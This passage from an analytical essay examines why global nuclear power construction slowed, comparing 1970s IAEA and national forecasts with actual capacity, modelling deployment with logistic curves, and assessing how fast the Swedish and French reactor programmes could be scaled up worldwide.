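Modis restored the method's straight lines for the years since 1965 by grouping coal with oil, and natural gas with hydropower. Using data up to 2018, he predicted that renewables other than hydropower would overtake nuclear power's share of primary energy in the late 2030s. Choosing the groups after seeing the data improved the fit to the past but did not make this forecast reliable. By 2024, wind and solar power already supplied 13% of the world's electricity, compared with 9% from reactors. If a TWh from either source is converted to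 primary energy in the same way, the overtaking came more than ten years earlier than he predicted.

### A slump in building without an accident

A fall in construction can also follow from the S-shaped curve itself. Le Bihan, Lapi and Halloy (2025), in *Modeling Technological Deployment and Renewal*, combined a logistic curve for total capacity with the replacement of equipment as it wears out:

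building in year t = growth in capacity + replacement of equipment retiring that year

Once capacity reaches its ceiling, new construction only replaces retired equipment. In the long run, the capacity built each year settles at the ceiling divided by the equipment's average lifetime. Before then, the amount built each year depends on how quickly the technology spread compared with how long the equipment lasts.

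If a technology spread slowly, its oldest equipment is already wearing out as growth ends, so replacement takes over smoothly. If it spread quickly, almost all the equipment is still fairly new when growth ends, so there is little to build. Construction then slumps and recovers about one equipment lifetime after the original boom, and this cycle repeats in weakening waves. The boundary between the two cases is a time constant τ of roughly 0.3 times the average lifetime.

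Nuclear power is far on the fast side of the dividing line. Le Bihan and colleagues fitted the logistic curve to world capacity and found a ceiling of 363.5 GW, a time constant of 4.35 years and a peak in growth in 1982. They assumed an average lifetime of 50 years, which puts the dividing line at a time constant of about 13.5 years. Smartphones, their other example, spread even faster, with a time constant of 2.5 years, but they last less than four years, and their sales levelled off without a slump.

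For reactors, the formula gives a peak growth rate of 363.5 / (4 × 4.35), or about 21 GW a year. Long-run replacement requires only 363.5 / 50, or 7.3 GW a year. The model predicts a deep trough between the growth peak and the replacement period, which matches the data: the ten-year average of grid connections fell by almost 90% between 1982 and the 2000s. Utilities have connected 6–7 GW a year since 2016, which is close to the long-run level, although China is mostly adding to its fleet rather than replacing old reactors.

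An industry that installs most of its fleet within about 20 years, using reactors that last 50, will nearly stop building for a while when it reaches its ceiling. The model therefore weakens a common argument for blaming Chernobyl, which is that only a severe shock could have made such a large industry almost stop building. The model's peak year, 1982, is also four years before the accident.

Le Bihan and colleagues fitted their logistic curve to data that include decades of nearly constant capacity, so its ceiling comes from the stall itself. The close fit (R² = 0.998) confirms only that growth levelled off. A logistic curve would fit about as well whether an accident, high costs or a lack of customers had stopped the growth. The team acknowledges that the final level of nuclear capacity depends on political decisions and that their model leaves out competition with other energy sources.

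A ceiling of 364 GW is hard to explain as saturation, because world electricity generation more than tripled between 1985 and 2024. Saturation makes more sense for single countries, above all France. For the world as a whole, the shortage of suitable new countries that Brutschin and colleagues describe may have had a similar effect. The main exceptions were countries with very large fossil fuel resources, such as Australia, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, according to a research summary from IIIEE, an institute at Lund University. But the shortage does not explain why countries that already had reactors met so much of their later demand with coal and gas.

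## Forecasts of nuclear growth made at the time and how they turned out

Forecasters in the 1970s projected nuclear growth with the data they had, and their forecasts were very inaccurate, which helps show how far to trust extrapolation. In May 1975, Goodman and Krymm of the IAEA expected the world to have 3,600 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000, with a maximum of 5,300 GW, but it had about 350 GW.

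### The 1975 forecast

The table compares their main forecast, which they called the reference case, with what happened.

| End of year | Forecast (GW) | Actual (GW) | Forecast divided by actual | Forecast growth since previous row (% a year) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1975 | 92 | 70 | 1.3 | – |
| 1980 | 255 | 133 | 1.9 | 23 |
| 1985 | 663 | 246 | 2.7 | 21 |
| 1990 | 1,355 | 318 | 4.3 | 15 |
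| 2000 | 3,600 | 350 | 10.3 | 10 |

Even the forecast for the end of 1975, made about seven months earlier, was roughly 30% too high. Part of that gap may come from different counting, since the same source's figure for 1970 is also 14% above the IAEA's current one.

In Goodman and Krymm's reference case, growth slows from 23% a year to 10%, which is less than the 13% that the industry achieved from 1975 to 1985. But the fleet would have been so large that 10% growth would have required utilities to add 225 GW a year in the 1990s, seven times the annual record for grid connections.

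Goodman and Krymm calculated the world total by adding estimates for three groups of countries. National experts supplied the figures for OECD countries. For developing countries, the IAEA had sent missions to 11 of them and extended the method to others. For the communist countries, Goodman and Krymm used official plans where they could, and they assumed that the Soviet programme would keep its past relationship to the American one, so any error in the American estimate also affected the Soviet one.

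The economic case for nuclear power looked overwhelming in 1975. Oil had quadrupled in price, and nuclear fuel was expected to cost at most 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 1.6 cents for oil. A utility would save about $70 a year on each kilowatt of capacity, enough to recover the extra cost of building a reactor within three or four years.

They also listed most of what later went wrong, including construction problems, shortages of components, high interest rates, licensing delays and public opposition. They wrote that several of these constraints were impossible to quantify. For the maximum case, they assumed that constraints specific to nuclear power would disappear within ten years and that utilities would choose by cost alone. The reference case is about a third lower, so in effect they expected the constraints to reduce capacity by that much. Actual capacity in 2000 was 93% below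 the maximum case.

Critics sometimes give 4,450 GW as the IAEA's forecast from this period. That number is exactly halfway between the reference case and the maximum, and probably comes from averaging them.

Goodman and Krymm knew how unstable such forecasts were. They collected successive forecasts of American nuclear capacity in 1980:

| Year of forecast | 1962 | 1964 | 1966 | 1967 | 1970 | 1971 | 1972 | 1974 |
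| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected in 1980 (GW) | 40 | 75 | 95 | 145 | 150 | 151 | 132 | 102 |

The forecast nearly quadrupled between 1962 and 1970, then fell by about 30% by 1974, even though fossil fuel had become much more expensive. The United States had just under 50 GW at the start of 1979, so the 1962 forecast was probably the closest. Forecasters in 1970 had eight more years of data than forecasters in 1962, but orders had grown rapidly during those years, and the 1970 forecasters expected the boom to continue.

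### Uranium and breeder reactors

Forecasts of thousands of gigawatts of reactors implied a large demand for uranium, which Goodman and Krymm calculated for the countries outside the communist bloc. In their reference case, annual demand rises from 19,000 tonnes in 1975 to 258,000 tonnes in 2000. Cumulative demand from 1973 onwards reaches 1.46 million tonnes by 1990 and 3.83 million by 2000.

Assured reserves recoverable for less than $15 per pound of uranium oxide came to 1.55 million tonnes. Reactors would have used almost all of that by 1990, or by about 1988 in the maximum case. Recycling plutonium from spent fuel would have extended the supply by little more than a year. Geologists expected to find about as much again in and around known uranium districts, which would have extended the supply to about 1997 by the same figures.

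Goodman and Krymm did not think uranium would stop nuclear growth. Paying $30 a pound instead of $15 would have added only about 0.13 cents per kilowatt-hour, and companies had hardly looked for ores in that price range. But prospectors would have had to find 230,000 tonnes a year by 1990, compared with an average of 65,000 in the previous eight years.

The calculation also relied on breeder reactors. These turn the common form of uranium, most of which ordinary reactors leave unused, into plutonium fuel. Goodman and Krymm thought advanced reactors might get 10 to 60 times as much energy from the same uranium. Their reference case has 43 GW of breeders in 1990 and 856 GW in 2000. Breeders would then have made up 29% of all nuclear capacity outside the communist countries, but only a few have been completed.

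The shortage never came, because demand stayed low and prospectors found more uranium. Reactors with a combined capacity of 396 GW needed about 59,200 tonnes of uranium in 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *Adequate uranium to meet demand, latest Red Book concludes*. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) estimated that identified resources worldwide recoverable for up to $130 per kilogram came to 6.14 million tonnes, enough for about a century at that rate. The 1973 price limit was about $39 per kilogram, or more than $200 after inflation, so the newer estimate is stricter.

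Those resources would run out much sooner under the extrapolations. Reactors needed about 150 tonnes of uranium a year per gigawatt in 2018. At that rate, the 3,100 GW needed to replace all fossil generation in 2024 would use about 460,000 tonnes a year and exhaust the identified uranium in 13 years. It would last 29 years with the 1,420 GW that would result from adding 30 GW a year since 1985, and 54 years with the 757 GW that would result from adding 13 GW a year.

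Uranium would not have run out on these dates, because higher demand would have funded more prospecting. But exponential growth would soon have required breeder reactors or much poorer ores, while ordinary reactors could have continued for decades under linear growth.

### Forecasts of electricity demand

Forecasters expected many reactors to be built partly because they expected electricity demand to grow quickly. In 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that by 2016 the country would need as much electricity as 3,000 large reactors could produce, according to Scientific American. About 500 would have been enough. Overestimating annual growth by about 4.3 percentage points is enough to produce a sixfold error over 42 years, and that is close to the difference between American demand growth before and after 1973.

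The commission forecast that the United States would have 850 to 1,400 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000. Actual capacity was 98 GW, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which also cites an official forecast of 1,200 GW. That forecast included nearly 700 GW of growth in the 1990s, when the American fleet shrank slightly.

Forecasts of total energy use had the same fault. According to the academy, a 2002 review by Craig, Gadgil and Koomey found that nearly all the American forecasts it examined from the 1970s greatly overestimated the energy the country would use in 2000, because they extended the growth of years when oil was cheap. Only Amory Lovins's forecast came close, though he had set out to show that renewable energy could power the country rather than to predict what the country would do.

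The PEON commission, which advised the French government on nuclear power, assumed that electricity use would roughly double every ten years, and it kept that assumption long after it stopped holding. Global Chance's *Nuclear Power*, a critical history of the French programme, compares the commission's forecasts with actual consumption, here in terawatt-hours.

| Year of forecast | For 1975 | For 1980 | For 1985 | For 1990 | For 2000 |
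| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1964 | 205 | 290 | 410 | – | – |
| 1970 | 200 | 285 | 400 | – | – |
| 1973 | 195 | 280 | 400 | – | 750 |
| 1976 | – | – | 365 | – | – |
| 1979 | – | – | – | 400–450 | 530–700 |
| Actual | 181 | 249 | 303 | 349 | 430 |

The rule was sensible in 1970, since French consumption had risen from 72 to 140 TWh in the previous ten years. From 1975 to 1985, consumption rose by only 67%. Yet the commission barely changed its forecast for 1985 until after the oil crisis, and in 1979 it still overestimated consumption in 1990 by at least 15%. In its last reports it envisaged 158 GW of reactors by 2000, including about 40 GW of breeders. EDF eventually built 58 ordinary reactors, with a total capacity of about 64 GW.

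Most of the error in the 1975 world forecast came from expecting utilities to choose reactors over other power stations, and less than half came from overestimating demand. Goodman and Krymm expected reactors to make up nearly 40% of the world's generating capacity in 2000, which implies a total of about 9,000 GW. In 1991, the IAEA's low estimate of total capacity in 2000 was 3,809 GW (Semenov, Guthrie and Tatsuta, *The future role of nuclear power in the global energy balance*). If reactors had made up 40% of this smaller total, the world would still have had about 1,500 GW of nuclear capacity, more than four times the actual figure.

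### How forecasts shrank before the accident

Utilities were already ordering fewer reactors when Goodman and Krymm published their forecast. Worldwide orders peaked at 52 reactors in 1974, then fell each year to 32, 20, 12 and 9 in 1978, according to Krymm and Charpentier (1980), in *Nuclear Power Development*. Orders peaked two years before construction starts did, and had fallen by more than 80% before the Three Mile Island accident.

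Krymm and Charpentier, also of the IAEA, now expected only 1,030 to 1,650 GW in 2000. Even this was three to five times the actual figure. For 1985, a few years ahead, they expected 289 to 353 GW, but the world had 246 GW.

They argued that the drop in orders had no economic explanation. Reactors were still cheaper than oil-fired stations and, in most industrial countries, cheaper than coal-fired ones, so they blamed human and political factors that had made every stage of a project uncertain. This explanation seems incomplete because it leaves out the slower growth in electricity demand.

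Forecasts continued to fall in the 1980s. In 1989 the IAEA published a chart of its low projections from 1980, 1982, 1984, 1986 and 1987, each lower than the one before. Only the 1987 projection clearly came after Chernobyl.

A rough calculation can separate the expected capacity lost before the accident from that lost after it. At the end of 1986, the world had about 272 GW of reactors in operation and 118 GW under construction. If builders had finished all the reactors under construction and kept starting new ones at the 1981–85 rate of 14.7 GW a year, and each new reactor had taken eight years to connect to the grid, those started from 1987 to 1992 would have added another 88 GW by the end of 2000. The total would have been about 480 GW, before subtracting closures.

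Expected capacity for 2000 had therefore fallen from 3,600 GW to at most about 480 GW, or by 87%, for reasons unrelated to Chernobyl. Actual capacity was 350 GW, another 27% lower. Some of that further drop was due to the accident, and some to closures and the Soviet collapse.

Forecasts made after 1986 were still too high, though by much less. Semenov and his colleagues at the IAEA acknowledged in 1991 that nuclear growth had consistently fallen short of forecasts. They projected that capacity would grow from 326 GW in 1990 to between 456 and 577 GW in 2010. Capacity in 2010 was 371 GW, so even the low estimate was 23% too high.

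### Forecasts that were too low

By 2000, with few reactors under construction, forecasters had begun to underestimate future nuclear capacity rather than overestimate it. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expected only 323 GW in 2020. The actual figure was 415 GW by the agency's own count, so the forecast was 22% too low, according to the World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power*. The forecast implied that closures would outnumber new reactors, but owners kept many old reactors running and China built dozens of new ones.

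In the same year, the association's predecessor, the Uranium Institute, forecast 395 GW for 2020. The actual figure was 398 GW by the association's count, which excludes the power that plants use themselves. That total includes Japanese reactors that had stood idle since the Fukushima accident, so the forecast was more accurate for capacity than it would have been for output.

Other forecasts of little change were also accurate. In 1997 the IAEA expected 360 GW for 2000, according to WISE International's *IAEA slower nuclear growth after Fukushima*, and was about 3% too high. A three-year forecast, though, is mostly a matter of counting reactors already under construction.

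The US Energy Information Administration projected 385 GW of nuclear capacity worldwide for 2025 in its 2004 outlook and 422 GW in its 2005 outlook, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. It raised the projection after energy demand grew unexpectedly fast. The world ended 2025 with 377 GW in operation, or 397 GW including suspended reactors, so the 2004 projection was close and the revision made it less accurate.

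The IAEA also raised its projections as interest in reactors revived. In 2007 it projected between 447 and 679 GW of nuclear capacity in 2030, according to Live Science's *Nuclear Power Has Bright Future*. The world would now have to add 70 GW in five years, or 14 GW a year, to reach even the lower figure. Grid connections averaged about 6 GW a year from 2021 to 2024, so the low projection will probably be too high again, unless Japan restarts most of its suspended reactors and builders elsewhere finish on time.

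Forecasters also underestimated nuclear power's competitors. Semenov and colleagues left solar and wind out of their list of practical large-scale sources. They cited the World Energy Council's 1989 conclusion that new and renewable sources would meet at most 3% of the world's energy demand in 2020. By 2024, wind and solar supplied more of the world's electricity than reactors did.

### The "nuclear energy scenario paradox"

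Many climate scenarios still include rapid nuclear growth. Von Hirschhausen, Steigerwald and colleagues (2023), in *Energy and Climate Scenarios Paradoxically Assume Considerable Nuclear Energy Growth*, examined the scenarios in the latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body. In these scenarios, nuclear output rises on average from about 3,000 TWh today to more than 6,000 TWh in 2050 and more than 12,000 TWh in 2100.

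The researchers call this the "nuclear energy scenario paradox", because they think new reactors have not been competitive and will not be in the foreseeable future. They attribute the optimism partly to links between civil and military nuclear programmes and partly to the industry's interest in its own survival. They want modellers to examine their assumptions more critically.

The record since 1975 is good reason to be suspicious of such projections, but it doesn't establish the motive. Forecasters of total American energy use made large errors in the same direction, and the IEA's forecast in 2000 was too low. The paradox is also weaker for scenarios that work backwards from a climate target, because a modeller can find that meeting the target requires more reactors without expecting anyone to build them.

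Still, nuclear output has fallen far short of such scenarios. In *Hits and Misses*, Pielke compared output with the IEA scenarios designed to reach a chosen goal and found that it had trailed all of them since 2010. He allows that the agency may have been wrong only about the timing.

### Projections for 2050

The IAEA raised its nuclear power projections in 2026 for the sixth year in a row, according to Hunt's *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060* (2026). In the low case, current trends continue and policies change little. The high case includes governments' plans for expansion. The IEA also raised its projections, according to World Nuclear News' *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA* (2026).

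| Projection | Capacity in 2050, 2026 edition (GW) | 2025 edition (GW) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IAEA, low case | 641 | 561 |
| IAEA, high case | 1,045 | 992 |
| IEA, policies already in place | 825 | 728 |
| IEA, policies in place and proposed | 886 | 784 |
| IEA, net zero emissions by 2050 | 1,203 | 1,079 |

The IEA's figures include the power that plants use themselves, so they are about 5% higher than the IAEA's for the same reactors. The IEA says none of its scenarios is a forecast.

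These projections assume far slower growth than those of the 1970s. From 377 GW at the end of 2025, capacity would have to grow by about 2% a year to reach the IAEA's low case and about 4% to reach its high case, compared with nearly 16% a year in Goodman and Krymm's reference case. Current construction also gives the projections some support, with nearly 90 GW being built in mid-2026, the most for more than 35 years.

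But meeting the projections would still require much faster building. The IAEA expects 521 GW of new reactors by 2060 in its low case and 1,017 GW in its high case, or about 15 and 29 GW a year. The low rate is well over twice the recent rate of grid connections. The high rate is close to the record set in 1984 and 1985, and utilities would have to maintain it for 35 years. After the IAEA's 1991 projection, actual growth was well under half of what the low case required. If growth fell short by as much again, capacity in 2050 would be below 510 GW.

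Two of the IAEA's assumptions resemble those of 1975. One is that small modular reactors, which have a capacity of up to 300 MW and which manufacturers hope to build largely in factories, will make up 28% of new capacity in the high case and 23% in the low case. Only the first few of these reactors are running or under construction. Goodman and Krymm relied on breeders for a similar share when that technology was also at an early stage.

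The IEA expects the disruption of Gulf oil and gas supplies in 2026 to strengthen nuclear power's revival, in what it calls an echo of the 1970s. But reactor orders fell every year from 1975 to 1978, as growth in electricity demand slowed. The IEA expects demand to keep growing this time because of electric vehicles, heating and data centres.

Faster growth in electricity demand would give utilities more reason to build reactors, but it would make it harder for reactors to replace fossil fuels. In the 2025 edition of the IEA's net-zero scenario, nuclear capacity reaches 1,079 GW in 2050, yet reactors supply only 8.5% of the world's electricity, a slightly smaller share than in 2024.

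## National programmes that built quickly, and where they stopped

Utilities worldwide have never connected more than about 31 GW of reactors in a year, but a few countries built much faster, relative to their size, than the world as a whole. Sweden and France are the usual examples. Sweden had started building its last reactor six years before the Chernobyl accident, and France had already cut its orders sharply by then.

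### Sweden

In 1965 Sweden decided to supplement its hydropower with reactors, mainly to avoid depending on the price of oil. By the early 1970s oil supplied about 75% of its energy and a fifth of its electricity, and electricity demand was growing by 7% a year, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Sweden*.

The state power board (now Vattenfall), private industry and large cities all owned power stations, and no single body ran the programme. Lönnroth (2006), in *Tjernobyl plus 20*, attributes the owners' coordination to long cooperation between Social Democratic governments and the Wallenberg group of companies, which controlled the reactor supplier ASEA. ASEA had gained its experience on state-developed heavy-water reactors, as Vattenfall's *Ågesta nuclear combined heat and power plant* recounts. It later designed and supplied nine of Sweden's twelve reactors.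 Vattenfall bought the other three from the American company Westinghouse.

Sweden's twelve reactors took a median of 5.7 years to build, according to *Potential for Worldwide Displacement of Fossil-Fuel Electricity by Nuclear Energy* (Qvist and Brook, 2015). From 1975 to 1986, the country's nuclear output grew by an average of 652 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per person each year. Qvist and Brook believe no country has added low-carbon electricity faster, relative to its population. By 1986, reactors supplied half of Sweden's electricity.

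Sweden's oil use fell by 40% between 1970 and 1986, from 350 to 209 TWh. Qvist and Brook also state that carbon dioxide emissions per person fell by 75% over the same period, but this is almost certainly wrong. Worldometer's *Sweden CO2 Emissions*, which uses a European Commission database, gives 11.9 tonnes per person in 1970 and 7.7 tonnes in 1986, a fall of 36%, which fits the fall in oil use much better.

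The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences considers the reactors the main reason that Swedish emissions halved over 42 years, but they were not the only one. Between 1970 and 1986, electricity used for heating rose by 21 TWh while oil use fell by 141 TWh. Even allowing for the heat that oil boilers waste, electric heating can directly account for perhaps a fifth of the fall in oil use. Reactors also replaced oil in power stations. But Dzebo and Nykvist (2017) point out in *Swedish heat energy system* that district heating replaced heating oil too, and Swedes burned more wood and other biomass. About three quarters of the fall in emissions per person came between 1979 and 1983, when utilities connected four reactors and oil was very expensive. In 1986 nuclear output per person rose more than in any other year, yet emissions rose slightly.

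Swedish utilities wanted 25 GW of nuclear capacity by 1990, according to *Summary of the Swedish nuclear power referendum* (Abrahamson and Johansson, 1980), but the country's twelve reactors came to only about 10 GW. After the Three Mile Island accident, parliament called a referendum for March 1980, and none of the three options allowed reactors beyond those already running, finished or under construction. Parliament then set 2010 as the date for closing them all. Builders started the last reactor, Oskarshamn 3, in May 1980 and connected it to the grid in March 1985.

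Weak demand would probably have stopped the expansion anyway. In 1974 a government commission predicted that Sweden would use 350 TWh of electricity in 2000, but it used less than 145 TWh. Kåberger, in *History of nuclear power in Sweden*, argues that industrial customers exaggerated their future needs because surplus power stations would keep electricity cheap. Kåberger is a critic of nuclear power, and this motive is hard to prove, but operators did sometimes have to turn reactors down for lack of demand. The last two reactors built had not recovered their capital costs when he wrote.

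Chernobyl affected Swedish closures more than construction. In 1988 parliament voted to close one reactor in 1995 and another in 1996, well before the 2010 deadline, according to Vattenfall's *Opposition to nuclear power*. Parliament dropped those dates in 1991. The two reactors at Barsebäck closed in 1999 and 2005.

### France

In France a small group of officials and engineers made the decisions. The PEON commission brought together the government, the state utility EDF and the atomic energy agency CEA. Grubler writes that they had agreed on a large programme before the 1973 oil crisis. Prime Minister Pierre Messmer then announced orders for 13 GW within two years.

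EDF ordered reactors in large batches. Of the 58 it built, 34 were 900 MW units based on the same Westinghouse design. EDF's head, Marcel Boiteux, recalled that when an engineer suggested an improvement, the company saved it for the next series: "right now, we change nothing." French reactors took an average of 76 months to build, compared with 108 in the United States. EDF connected about 50 GW to the grid between 1980 and 1990.

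Construction costs roughly tripled over the French programme, but running costs stayed flat. Grubler (2012), in *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program*, puts the average total cost at about 0.2 francs per kWh, or 3 US cents in 1998 money, which he considers attractive.

Nuclear and hydropower now supply over 80% of French electricity, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in France*. The effect on oil use was more limited, because power stations used little of the remaining oil. In 2007 France used 1.5 tonnes of oil per person, while Italy, which had no working reactors, used 1.3 tonnes.

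France's programme slowed almost three years before Chernobyl. In late July 1983 the government announced that it would order two reactors that year, two in 1984 and perhaps only one in 1985, after ordering three a year since 1981. In the contemporary Reuters report *Glut of energy embarrasses France*, Maitland explains that a government study group had found that existing capacity would easily cover growth in demand. Politics also played some part, since the Socialists had promised to curb the programme when they won power in 1981. But their cut was milder than expected, and opponents of nuclear power thought it far too small.

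By 1985 EDF had built or ordered 54 of its 58 reactors, according to Global Chance. It sought other uses for its surplus electricity. France exported about 77 TWh a year, a fifth of its nuclear output, and builders installed electric heating in two-thirds of new homes. EDF also adapted its reactors to follow changes in demand. This reduces their output, and the reduction has grown recently as solar and wind power expanded while French electricity use stagnated. EDF turned its reactors down by 33 TWh in 2025, up from 15 TWh in 2019, according to figures quoted in the Renew Extra Weekly blog post *France cuts green power targets and EDF* (2026). The 2025 reduction was about 8% of what the reactors could otherwise have produced.

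### Countries with little left to replace

A country that already gets most of its electricity from reactors has little fossil generation left for new ones to replace. The table shows electricity production per person in 2003, in kWh, from figures in Lönnroth.

| Country | Nuclear | Hydro and wind | Fossil fuels | Nuclear share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | 7,167 | 1,060 | 903 | 78% |
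| Sweden | 7,525 | 6,016 | 956 | 50% |
| Switzerland | 3,710 | 4,978 | 135 | 41% |
| Germany | 2,000 | 529 | 4,574 | 28% |
| Japan | 1,881 | 850 | 5,336 | 23% |
| OECD average | 1,926 | 1,224 | 5,312 | 22% |

Saturation is a good explanation for why building stopped in France and Sweden, but not in Germany or Japan, which still generated at least five times as much electricity per person from fossil fuels as France did. If the OECD countries as a group had reached France's nuclear share, their reactors would have produced about 3.5 times as much electricity as they did.

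National saturation also changes how one should extrapolate the world total, which is the sum of many national S-curves. Suppose ten countries each follow an S-curve with a time constant of three years and end up with 50 GW. If all ten grow fastest in 1984, their total rises from 104 GW in 1980 to 396 GW in 1988, but grows by only 24 GW after 1993. If one country starts every five years instead, the total grows by about 10 GW a year for half a century. A forecaster who extrapolated the rapid growth of 1984 would have implicitly assumed that another group of countries was about to start building.

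Many countries' nuclear programmes grew fastest at around the same time. Vinichenko, Jewell and Jacobsson (2023), in *Historical diffusion of nuclear, wind and solar power in different national contexts*, fitted S-curves to nuclear output in 20 countries. Among the countries where growth was no longer accelerating, the median year of fastest growth was 1984, and the middle half fell between 1980 and 1985.

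As with the global curve, a good fit doesn't show what stopped the growth, so these dates are only weak evidence against a Chernobyl effect. The French and Swedish decisions are better evidence because their dates don't depend on a fitted curve.

### Scaling Sweden and France up to the world

Qvist and Brook asked how long the world would take to replace fossil electricity if it built reactors as fast as Sweden had. They divided the yearly growth in Swedish nuclear output by population, and separately by gross domestic product (GDP) in 2005 dollars. They then applied both rates to the world in 2014–15.

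| Swedish period | Added each year, kWh per person | Added each year, kWh per $1,000 of GDP | Years to replace fossil electricity, by population | By GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1962–86, from start of research | 322.5 | 12.4 | 6.5 | 19.2 |
| 1966–86, from first construction | 383.9 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 16.1 |
| 1972–86, from first connection | 536.6 | 20.6 | 3.9 | 11.5 |
| 1975–86, steady building | 652.3 | 24.9 | 3.2 | 9.5 |
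| 1982–86, fastest five years | 740.0 | 26.5 | 2.8 | 8.9 |

For the steady building of 1975–86, the calculation by population uses 7.21 billion people and 15,100 TWh of fossil electricity:

652.3 kWh × 7.21 billion = about 4,700 TWh added each year

15,100 / 4,700 = 3.2 years

The calculation by GDP uses a world economy of $63.7 trillion:

24.9 kWh × 63.7 billion = about 1,590 TWh added each year

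15,100 / 1,590 = 9.5 years

Scaling Sweden's building rate to the world by population assumes that the average person can afford as much construction as a Swede. If each gigawatt generates 7.3 TWh a year, the world would have to connect about 640 GW a year, far more than the combined capacity of all the reactors now operating. Scaling by GDP is more reasonable, because average world income was about a third of Sweden's while Sweden was building its reactors, but it still implies connecting nearly 220 GW a year.

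For their main estimate, Qvist and Brook therefore used GDP and slower average rates that include the years before any reactor was running. They added the replacement of existing reactors, which raised the total to 17,700 TWh, and another 20% in case electricity demand grows faster than GDP. They did the same calculation for France. On average, reaching that output would take about 25 years at the Swedish rate and 34 years at the French rate.

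| Programme | TWh added each year | Equivalent GW a year | Years, by Qvist and Brook | Years if GDP grows 2% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sweden 1966–86 | 936 | 128 | 22.7 | 30 |
| Sweden 1962–86 | 790 | 108 | 27.0 | 39 |
| France 1974–95 | 707 | 97 | 30.0 | 46 |
| France 1968–2000 | 561 | 77 | 38.1 | 72 |

The last column corrects what looks like an error in the calculation. Dividing the electricity needed by the yearly additions gives the right answer if the economy stays the same size. If it grows, a larger economy can build more reactors each year, but it also needs more electricity, and the reactors from the early years came from a smaller economy. With GDP growing at a continuous rate g, and T₀ as the original answer, the true time T follows from:

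total additions = needs at time T

(e^(g × T) − 1) / g = T₀ × e^(g × T)

T = −ln(1 − g × T₀) / g

If demand grows by 2% a year, the Swedish estimates rise to 30–39 years and the French to 46–72 years. At 3%, the slower French programme would never catch up. If the 20% allowance is instead read as covering all growth in demand, it implies growth of well under 1% a year.

### Whether other countries could have copied them

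Qvist and Brook make some reasonable arguments that other countries could build as fast. Countries with reactors and established regulators produce over 90% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. A utility can now buy a finished design, whereas Sweden spent years developing its own. Sweden and France also built quickly without concern about the climate.

But both countries had unusual institutions, and Qvist and Brook don't try to identify which ones mattered. Grubler doubts that other countries could copy the French system, or that France could repeat it today. Vinichenko and colleagues found that stronger states were no more likely to have adopted nuclear power by now. However, their finding is about whether a country has a working nuclear industry at all, and building 50 GW in a decade is much harder.

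Finance would have been another obstacle. In the early 1980s EDF owed nearly twice its annual revenue, a debt that a private company could hardly have sustained. Sweden now needs state support to build even a few reactors. Its parliament approved loans in 2025 for up to about 5 GW, and the government expects to lend 220 billion kronor ($23 billion) over 12 years. The utility Fortum had concluded that new reactors would not be profitable at market prices unless someone else shared the risk.

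A skilled workforce and the factories to supply it take years to build up. France slowed work on its last reactors partly to preserve jobs and skills. Qvist and Brook acknowledge that the world would need more heavy steel forges, mines and fuel plants, and eventually reactors that use uranium more efficiently. Even their slowest case requires an average of 77 GW a year, two and a half times the most ever connected to the grid in one year.

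Large reactors also suit large grids. Vinichenko and colleagues found that countries with bigger economies were more likely to adopt nuclear power. France could sell its surplus to its neighbours, and Sweden had almost as much hydropower as nuclear power, which helped it match supply to demand. If every country had built as France did, surplus power would have had far fewer buyers.

The evidence on recent costs is thin. Qvist and Brook compared the Swedish reactors with eight that utilities in China, India and South Korea connected between 2012 and April 2014. These took a median of 5.1 years to build and cost a median of $1,364 per kilowatt, about the same as in Sweden. But the recent costs come from press releases, and the Swedish costs from only two plants. Choosing reactors by completion date also leaves out delayed projects such as Olkiluoto in Finland and Flamanville in France, which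 Qvist and Brook treat as exceptions. The estimate of 25 to 34 years doesn't use these costs, but they support the claim that the world could afford to build that fast.

The choice of countries probably matters most. Qvist and Brook picked Sweden because it had expanded nuclear power fastest relative to its size, and added France as a larger example. These two countries show what was possible under favourable conditions, so they are a poor basis for estimating what most countries would have done.

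### Nuclear, wind and solar power compared

Vinichenko and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring growth in every sizeable country where growth had gone far enough. Their sample covers 67 countries that together account for over 95% of the world's electricity. For each country, they took the yearly increase in output at the steepest point of its S-curve, or the recent increase if growth was still accelerating, and divided it by total electricity supply.

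| Fastest growth, % of electricity supply per year | Nuclear | Wind | Solar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median country | 2.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Fastest country | 9.8 (France) | 2.9 (Portugal) | 2.3 (Australia) |
| Western Europe (nuclear) or EU (wind, solar) | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Asia | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| World | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Once a country had adopted nuclear power, its nuclear output usually grew faster than wind or solar output did later, but wind and solar spread to new countries faster. Nuclear power took 23 years to go from two countries to twenty, while wind took 15 and solar 10. By the time of the study, nuclear power was established in 30 of the 67 countries, wind in 39 and solar in 42. Most of the countries with none of the three were major energy exporters.

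The ranking depends on the measure. Solar capacity grew more than twice as fast as nuclear capacity, but a gigawatt of solar panels produces much less electricity in a year than a gigawatt of nuclear. Renewables also grew faster in absolute terms, because the world's electricity system was about two and a half times smaller in the mid-1980s. Growth relative to total supply is the better measure of how quickly a technology can replace fossil fuels. However, the solar figures are already out of date, because solar growth was still accelerating.

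The regional rates give a more realistic extrapolation than France or Sweden alone. If reactors add a fraction a of total supply each year and demand grows at rate d, the nuclear share s changes by:

yearly change in s = a − d × s

The share therefore levels off at a / d. If it had started at 15% in 1985 and demand had grown by 3% a year, the fastest worldwide rate, 1.4%, would have raised the nuclear share to about 37% in 2024, with a limit of 47%. Western Europe's rate of 3.0% would have raised it to about 74% in 2024, enough to replace nearly all fossil generation. But the whole world would have had to sustain that rate for almost four decades, and Western Europe reached it only briefly after the oil crises.

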